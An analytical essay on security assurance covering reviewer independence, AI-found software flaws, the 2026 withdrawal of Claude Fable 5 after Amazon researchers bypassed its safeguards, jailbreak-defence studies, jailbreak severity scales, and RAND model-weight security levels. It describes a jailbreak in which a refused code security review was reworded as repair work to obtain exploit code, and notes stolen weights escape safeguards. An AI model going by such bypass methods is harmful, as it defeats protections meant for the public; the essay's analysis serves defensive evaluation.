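An experiment gives a rough value for *p*. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the average reviewer found 2.33, or a third of them. More experienced developers were not reliably better, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Choosing a reviewer for long experience or few false alarms might therefore have been a mistake.

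If *p* is a third, a single reviewer misses a given flaw 67% of the time, but ten independent reviewers all miss it less than 2% of the time. Together, ten such reviewers would have about an 88% chance of finding all seven flaws, and fifteen would have about a 98% chance. Edmundson and colleagues tested this by drawing random groups from their 30 developers. Groups of ten found all seven about 80% of the time, and groups of fifteen about 95%. The real groups did somewhat worse than the formula predicts because some flaws were harder to find than others.

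The shortfall can be much greater. Suppose half of a system's flaws are familiar ones that each reviewer finds two times out of three, and the other half depend on mathematics that none of the reviewers has learned. The average reviewer still finds a third of all the flaws, as in the experiment, so we could not distinguish the two situations by testing reviewers individually.

| Number of reviewers | Share of flaws missed if every flaw is equally easy to find | Share missed if half are invisible to everyone |
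|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 50% |

In the second case, hiring more people of the same kind soon wastes money, and one reviewer with different training would help more than another hundred like them. SIKE's reviewers seem to have been in this position before two researchers applied Kani's theorem. Swiss Post's 3,000 attackers were in the same position on the shuffle.

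The same reasoning applies to programs that check one another. The experts who advised the Chancellery recommended running control and verification software from different makers, and expected this to increase security exponentially. That follows from the formula if the programs fail independently. But in 2019 the flaw was also in Scytl's specification, which described the insecure way of generating the parameters and included no instruction for auditors to check them. A second company could have implemented a verifier correctly from that specification and still accepted the false proofs.

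### Estimating what nobody has found

Two reviewers' lists can also give an estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists count fish in a lake by a similar method. They mark some fish, return them to the water, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose the first reviewer finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer has found a fraction *m*/*n*₁ of the first one's flaws. If that reviewer is equally good at finding all the others, *n*₂ must be the same fraction of the total, and the total is about

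*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

For example, if one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If the system also contains 20 flaws that neither reviewer could have recognised, their lists and the estimate of four stay the same, although 24 flaws remain. The estimate can also be far too high if one reviewer reads the cryptography and the other reads the website's code, because their lists may hardly overlap even if the two have found nearly everything. If both reviewers find nothing, which is the result designers most like to advertise, the formula gives zero divided by zero and so provides no estimate.

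The Swiss case shows that closely matching reports can mislead. Three teams independently found the shuffle flaw. If a manager had applied the formula to any two of their reports, each listing only that flaw, it would have estimated one flaw in total. Haines and colleagues later described several more ways to cheat.

Even reviewers with the same knowledge may start in different places. *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how much experts' priorities vary. The researchers extracted 374 separate recommendations from 1,264 documents of online security advice and asked 41 security professionals and 1,586 ordinary users to assess them. The professionals considered 89% of the recommendations effective and, between them, placed 118 different ones among the top five things a user should do.

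This study was about advice to the public, so it does not directly measure how well experts judge a particular design. But the professionals' readiness to call almost everything effective is what one would expect from Herley's argument, since events rarely show that a precaution is useless. Their disagreement over priorities matters when a client hires reviewers for a fixed number of days, because two experts who start in different places will report few of the same flaws, even if they would agree about every flaw once they saw it. They are more useful as a pair for that reason, but the estimate based on their overlap is less reliable. A client can reduce the problem by asking each reviewer to record which parts they examined and for how long, then comparing their findings only on the parts both covered.

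Clients can also plant flaws and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures *p* directly, much as Edmundson and colleagues did with an application whose vulnerabilities were already known, but only for the kinds of flaw the client knows how to plant. Swiss Post is unlikely to have thought of planting a badly generated commitment parameter in 2017 unless it already understood the danger.

### AI reviewers and old code

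In 2026 AI models found flaws in several programs that had already been heavily reviewed. Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high in severity. In April Mozilla released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Firefox's code had been public for more than twenty years, and Mozilla had long paid outsiders for reporting flaws in it. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the flaw.

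Mozilla said it had seen no flaw in the Firefox results that an elite human researcher could not have found. If so, people missed these flaws because there are few such researchers and a great deal of code, not because finding them required unknown ideas. This is the favourable case for the formula (1 − *p*)ᵏ, in which every additional reviewer helps, and AI makes additional reviewers cheap.

A hundred runs of one model are less independent than a hundred separate reviewers, because the copies learned from the same data and are likely to overlook many of the same things. They still differ somewhat, since copies of Mythos Preview disagreed over the attack on HAWK. The Firefox results suggest how wrong an estimate from such copies could be. If Mozilla had run Opus 4.6 twice and found nearly the same 22 vulnerabilities each time, the overlap formula would have suggested that few remained, but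 a better model found hundreds within about two months.

A client can learn more by comparing the findings of human specialists and models from different companies, and by looking closely at anything only one of them found. Anyone can do this with Swiss Post's voting system, because the law requires Swiss Post to publish the code. Outsiders who want to examine an AI lab's own systems depend on the access the lab grants them.

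## Claude Fable 5: experts disagree over whether a safeguard failed

AI labs build safeguards into their models to stop them from giving dangerous help, and they report how well these safeguards did in tests. Outsiders have good reason to discount such reports, because researchers have repeatedly published good results after testing a defence for an AI system against known attacks, and then someone else has defeated it with an attack adapted to that defence.

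In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences for programs that recognise images. They completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh, each time within the threat model its designers had stated. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 of the defences they had chosen, although the designers had tried to adapt their own test attacks to those defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, including some against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. Their attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

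Counting the partial defeat, researchers beat 32 of the 34 defences. This was not a random sample, since researchers tend to pick defences they expect to beat, and most of these were academic prototypes. But the designers' own figures predicted very little. A designer usually adjusts a defence until the known attacks fail, and after that those attacks reveal little about it. Few people go on to try new attacks, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three papers.

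### A theorem about guardrails

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Vassilev builds on the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent list of basic rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements to the list doesn't help, because the longer list leaves out another. In the same way, a developer who adds a guardrail against a newly discovered prompt will still face some other prompt that works. (The result must concern models that remain useful, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack.)

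The theorem refutes any claim that a model can never be jailbroken, but it does not show how hard a successful prompt is to find, which matters more. Every ordinary cipher has a similar weakness. One of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys for AES-128 will always unlock the message, and the cipher protects people only because nobody can search through that many keys. Vassilev therefore recommends constant red-teaming, frequent updates and plans for quick recovery, to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. But while cryptographers can calculate how much computation it takes to try every key, the effort needed to find a jailbreak depends on the ingenuity of future attackers.

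### Released on Tuesday, withdrawn on Friday

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the day of NIST's announcement. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. To make Fable 5 safe for everyone, Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI programs that block requests and answers that look harmful.

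Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says these safeguards were meant to make any jailbreak either narrow, working only in specific circumstances, or very expensive to find. Anthropic did not claim they would stop every jailbreak. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help.

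On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

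The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. Officials told Politico (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026) that they had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". They said they had begged Anthropic for hours to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more time and information but promised nothing. A person close to Anthropic said officials did not beg, but set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

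The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export-control law to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Within days, security experts published an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the order. The letter had 54 signatories at first (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*) and nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the organisations that had prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department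 on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

### What the researchers got the model to do

Amazon's report is not public. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, wrote during the ban that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to her Luta Security post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but complied when they reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

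Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only the test scripts. Both may be describing the same code, since a good way to test a patch is to attack the program again and see whether the attack still works. Still, "a script that tests a patch" sounds much more innocent than "code that exploits a flaw", and readers can't judge which description is fairer without seeing the report.

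Anthropic chose Moussouris, sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion, which makes her a commissioned reviewer whether or not it paid her. Her post does not mention a fee or any limit on what she could publish. She was well qualified to judge whether the researchers had asked for normal defensive work, having created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying outsiders who report flaws. She also serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an unnamed source's claim that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice may have made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether her description of the report is accurate, but a reviewer whom both sides had accepted in advance would have been harder to dismiss.

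The signatories of the open letter had not read the report, as Moussouris acknowledged, so their agreement adds almost nothing to her account of what Amazon found. It is better evidence of what other AI models can do, because many signatories used such models in their work every day. The NSA had seen Amazon's findings, but officials did not say publicly what the agency had concluded. Outsiders could not check the evidence, as with the NSA's later warning about encryption.

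### Did the safeguard fail?

The officials had a better case than their critics usually allowed. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, and the safeguards were all that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Those safeguards blocked a request but allowed much the same work when it was described differently. If a bypass turned up within three days of release, after thousands of hours of testing, there were probably others. As Kahn points out, a model has to find flaws before it can repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). On this view, Anthropic could not ask the public to rely on its safeguards and then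 dismiss the first flaw found in them.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had got only as far as a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through, and it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets a blocked request through has defeated the safeguard, but may still be far from getting anything dangerous. Moussouris went further and said the behaviour should never have been blocked, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the result.

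Amazon's researchers did not disprove Anthropic's claim about Fable 5, because Anthropic had said that narrow jailbreaks would exist, and this seems to have been one. But a claim that allows for narrow jailbreaks is hard to refute, because the company can call almost any single finding narrow. The officials applied a simpler standard, that a safeguard fails when it lets through what it was set to refuse, and by that standard it failed. People easily switch between the two standards. Moussouris's post, for example, introduces the report as research on "guardrail bypass techniques" and later says that what the researchers did "is not a guardrail bypass".

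A detailed list of what the classifiers were supposed to block would have helped. Stamos says, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that the documents published with the model gave some detail and never promised that it would refuse all security work. But Anthropic published its full list only after it had restored the model. The list has four categories:

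- **Benign:** work that the classifiers are not meant to block, such as repairing simple or already identified flaws.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can also find. Anthropic expects to allow much of this but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that professionals do but that could cause serious harm, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. The classifiers are meant to block it.
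- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware.

Most of what Moussouris describes falls into the first two categories. The exploit demonstration is more awkward for Anthropic, because exploit development is on the list of things to block. Anthropic still treats the whole finding as borderline, arguing that the work was routine and that weaker models could do it too. That is a reasonable argument about harm, but it does not show that the classifiers worked as intended.

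### How much help an attacker gained

After the shutdown, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. For the exploit demonstration, it names eight models and says all of them succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without the report. But Amazon and the government had the report and could have disputed Anthropic's result, and the open letter also said that other models could do this kind of work.

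This is strong evidence that the bypass, as Amazon demonstrated it, gave an attacker almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else it might have unlocked. A test on simple flaws can't show whether Fable 5 would have used its full ability on harder ones. To find out, testers would need to check whether the same rewording gets Fable 5 to find flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have published such a test.

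Stamos gives some reason to think that Fable 5 would have failed it. Mythos stands out because it can work for hours through an enormous program, find many flaws and combine them into a complete attack. He says Amazon got Fable 5 to find individual flaws but did not claim to have unlocked that ability. But the researchers may not have tried. Stamos had not read their report, and nobody has said publicly how long they worked.

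The officials might therefore have been justified in wanting Fable 5 offline for a few days while somebody ran the harder test. The evidence for a ban of almost three weeks is much weaker. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities those safeguards blocked. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offers another explanation, that officials feared Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

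Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been fighting publicly since March over the military use of Anthropic's models. Stamos thought officials had either overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or used it as an excuse to punish the company. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, thinks such restrictions may sometimes be right, but he said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that they need clear rules and consistent standards.

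### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, and the difference matters if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt were 0.1%, this would fall to about 10%. Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, so it might notice somebody who tried 100 times. Anthropic says, too, that an answer that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

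Both figures are for one known technique, so they can't show how well the classifier would do against somebody who studied it and changed the technique. Outsiders defeated the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* that way.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department that imposed the ban has experts who thought highly of the safeguards. But CAISI does not seem to have published the verdict itself, and nobody else can tell what "extraordinarily strong" means without knowing which attacks its researchers tried and for how long.

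The new classifier also wrongly blocks more ordinary coding requests. A small error rate can inconvenience many people when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier stops 99% of those but also 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 attacks and 9,999 innocent requests, or about a hundred innocent requests for every attack. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, though often a worse one. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she says this happened. She had also written that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, which looks too strong if Anthropic's block rate is right.

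Better public evidence came on 29 July, when the nonprofit FAR.AI published its own tests of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how researchers combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

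| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

This is close to the measure that Vassilev's argument calls for, since it measures how hard it is to find an attack. It also comes from an organisation that tested every model in the same way. By the 3/*n* rule, fewer than about 0.3% of random combinations from the same toolkit would be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. But attackers do not have to choose at random. On Grok 4.5, random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and expert-guided attacks produced 385. Per attempt, the expert-guided attacks were about twelve times as productive. Somebody with a technique outside the toolkit might do better still. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and AI Frontiers'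 *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have got GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had a perfect score, to help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI's definition also leaves out narrower attacks. An attack that worked on 70% of cybersecurity requests would not count as universal, and neither would the bypass that Amazon reported. The result therefore supports Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 are hard to find, but it does not show how many narrow ones exist or how dangerous they are.

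### A common scale for jailbreaks

Software companies have long rated flaws on a shared scale called CVSS, so that customers know which to repair first. In June officials and Anthropic had no such scale for jailbreaks. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four scores:

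- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it.

If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. Reviewers may raise a rating if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

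In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a very similar scale, with four scores from zero to three. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the scale yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. This scale too gives most weight to what an attacker gains over existing tools. The Forum stresses that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless.

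On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0. Anthropic helped write the rule that would decide the dispute in its favour, which warrants a little suspicion, but the rule is sensible and Amazon helped write it too. The rule would also have given the two sides something definite to argue about in June, because testers can quickly check whether weaker models do the same thing. The letter from Congress to the Commerce Department included almost exactly that question.

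The rule works less well when several companies rely on it at once. Suppose two labs' models can both be tricked into the same harmful task. Each lab can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds nothing because the other model already offers the help, so both jailbreaks are rated zero and attackers keep the help. If anyone can download the other model, as with Kimi K2.7, there may be nothing to be done, since nobody can recall the copies. If the other model is private, the two labs could remove the help by acting together, but rating each jailbreak separately gives neither lab a reason to start.

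The scales also rate a jailbreak only on what somebody has shown it can do. The officials were worried about what else this one might do, and a rating of zero based on a test with simple flaws would not have addressed that concern. Reviewers may raise a rating in such cases, but they would need the harder test to know by how much.

All these ratings assume that an attacker has to go through the company's safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers are separate programs that Anthropic runs alongside the model, so a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without them.

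## AI model weights: can a lab know it would keep out a state?

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's safeguards and avoids most of the cost of making the model, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

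Before training a model that it considers too dangerous to release, a lab needs to know whether an attempt to steal it would succeed. Its government needs to know because a rival state that stole the model could catch up immediately and use it to attack other countries' software. The public also has a stake because it relies on safeguards that would not constrain a thief.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

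RAND listed 38 ways to steal a lab's weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff, picking up a computer's stray radio signals and taking over the lab by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of targets. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a Security Level for each.

| Level | Attackers | What a system at this level should do |
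|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | "can likely thwart" them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | "can likely thwart most" attempts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | "can likely thwart" them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | "can likely thwart most" operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations |

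The assurance is weakest at SL5, the highest security level. A lab could meet the definition of SL5 and still lose its weights to some of the operations that level is meant to resist.

For each route and each class of attacker, RAND also gives a score from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation is to succeed. The scores are expert judgements, though they can look like measurements. A RAND press release, for example, puts an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software below 20%, and the most capable state's above 80%. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked for leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It asked them for estimates, showed them draft scores, and held workshops where they could argue. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes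 the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. It ignored an expert's score only when known attacks contradicted it.

The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, but disagreed much more about states. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. A score of 80% for a state is therefore not its chance of stealing the weights from a lab with SL3 defences. The definitions of the security levels contain no probabilities.

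### From 262 controls to a failed attack

"SL3" can mean an outcome, in which crime syndicates and insiders fail to steal the weights, or a list of measures that experts think would produce that outcome. RAND generally put each measure at the lowest level where some attacker could feasibly use the route it blocks, then revised the lists with its experts. Someone who says a lab is "at SL3" may have checked the list or judged the outcome. As with certified chips, a lab can comply with every item and still not resist the attacker.

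RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) makes the list much more definite. It proposes 262 controls to block 31 routes, adapted from a NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. RAND expects a lab could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. This is an improvement because a lab and an auditor can go through the 262 controls and agree on which are missing, whereas they could not settle in that way whether the lab "resists organised crime".

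A simple calculation shows how much remains uncertain when every item is in place. Suppose the controls stop a thief 99% of the time on each of the 31 routes, that the routes are independent, and that any one of them leads to the weights. A thief who tries them all succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%.

To bring this down to 1%, the controls would have to work about 99.97% of the time on every route. Real thefts usually combine several routes, so the true figure could be much lower. An auditor who confirms that a control exists has not measured whether it works 99% or 99.97% of the time, and the answer depends heavily on that difference.

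RAND's remedy is to make the thief get through several independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a thief has a chance *q* of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all *k* of them is *qᵏ*. With *q* at one half, two layers let the thief through 25% of the time and eight layers only 0.4%. Now suppose there is also a chance *c* that the thief finds something that opens every layer at once, such as an administrator with all the keys or a flaw in a chip that all the layers rely on. The chance of theft becomes

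*c* + (1 − *c*)*qᵏ*.

If *c* is 10%, going from two layers to eight lowers the chance of theft only from about 33% to about 10%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 10%. RAND warns of one such shortcut, a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. A lab that wants to claim SL5 therefore has to show that its eight layers don't share a weakness, which is much harder than showing that it has eight layers.

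### What the labs say about themselves

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced a standard called ASL-3, meant partly to stop people from illicitly obtaining the company's model weights. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3. It does not cover states that target the company with new methods, and shortly before it took effect Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, although insiders are one of the main threats SL3 is meant to address. Anthropic later wrote that the standard "did prove feasible", which refers to putting the measures in place, not to testing them against a capable attacker.

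Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had also built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is evidence of effort, but it doesn't indicate how many problems are left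 or how many of the 18,000 would have helped a thief.

Babel's Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times story describes similar steps at OpenAI. The company kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, checked fingerprints at the doors of some rooms, and let nothing connect to the internet without specific approval.

These claims all describe security measures, but Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 addresses whether its security is sufficient. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level.

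Anthropic's admission of a security shortfall is more believable than a reassurance would be, because a company usually loses by admitting such a thing. The loss may be small here, since the remark about other developers makes the shortfall look normal, and a company that wants government help has a reason to say it can't manage alone. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not. Anthropic also describes the plans in its published security roadmaps as "public goals" and "not hard commitments", so outsiders can grade its progress but cannot hold it to a particular level of security.

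### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, according to Protothema. Reuters could not independently verify the story (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*).

The published accounts omit who carried out the assessments, when, and who paid for them. They also omit whether the assessors tried to break in or compared the labs' controls with a list, and, if they used a list, whether it was RAND's 2024 list or the 262 controls from August. The meaning of "slightly below" depends on the method. On a checklist, a lab that lacked five minor controls would be slightly below SL3, and so would a lab that lacked only one, even if that gap left the weights open to any employee.

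Two former officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs should "be required to do a lot more". Their agreement is some evidence, but Neuberger is also among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, so her opinion is not an independent check on RAND's scale. In response, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Anthropic said protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that companies and governments have to handle together.

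For Anthropic, the ratings add little to what the company had already admitted. They are more informative about OpenAI, but only to the extent that one trusts two unnamed people. SL3 is a defence against criminals and insiders, so even a lab that fully reached it would have no good reason to expect to keep out a determined state. The available evidence supports a fairly confident "no" for both companies today, but a later "yes" would need much better evidence, for the reason Herley gave about passwords.

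### A theft that nobody notices

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, involving Meta and Mistral. Both leaks became known because somebody put the weights online, which an intelligence agency would not do.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a state will steal its weights this year, and a 10% chance that it would notice. If the year passes without an alarm, the chance that a theft has taken place is

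(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

The lab has learned almost nothing from the quiet year. If it could notice 90% of thefts, the same year would lower the chance that a theft had occurred to about 2%. How much a clean record shows therefore depends on how well the lab can detect a theft, and labs don't publish figures for that.

One incident suggests that Anthropic's detection was imperfect even against people far less capable than a state. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, then contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors used the models but took no weights, and Anthropic may watch its weights much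 more closely than it watched those keys.

The public record of attacks on other organisations is also a poor guide. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew about had never become public. Estimates of the danger based on public cases will therefore be too low. Estimates based on the market prices of attacks have a similar bias, because a state can cheaply reuse an attack it already owns.

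### Who could test it

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the highest level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No lab can hire such a team to test its security, but it can hire an outside red team, and RAND's SL3 list calls for an elite one with substantial funding and access to the design and code. A hired team still cannot lawfully extort an engineer or bribe a supplier's staff, and no client will wait five years for it to get an agent promoted. If the team fails, the lab has learned something only about the routes the team was allowed to take.

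Testers can avoid part of this problem by starting inside, as the red team did on DARPA's helicopter. The lab gives them something a state might have obtained, such as an administrator's laptop or control of one server, and sees whether the remaining layers hold. Nobody has to know how the state would have got that far. The lab could also repeat the exercise with a different layer switched off each time, to look for the shared weaknesses that make eight layers no better than one. If the target is a dummy file as large as the real weights, the lab loses nothing when the testers steal it and learns whether its alarms went off. That would provide the missing detection rate, at least for thieves who behave like the testers.

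Such tests are still expensive and somewhat dangerous. Testers have to work on the systems the lab actually uses, where a mistake could interrupt a training run or create a new vulnerability, and a thief who got hold of their final report could use it to plan a break-in. Other industries accept comparable risks. American nuclear power stations, for example, have to undergo a mock armed attack at least once every three years. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, with AI labs in mind.

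Government testers could try methods that private teams have never heard of. If NSA specialists attacked a lab with every method they had seen other states use, and failed, that would be much stronger evidence of the lab's security than a private team's failure. They would probably not reveal what they had tried, though, so the lab would learn the result but not the reasons for it, and the public might not be told the result at all. If they got in through a flaw that the NSA was using against somebody else, the agency would have to choose between telling the lab and keeping its access to that other target.

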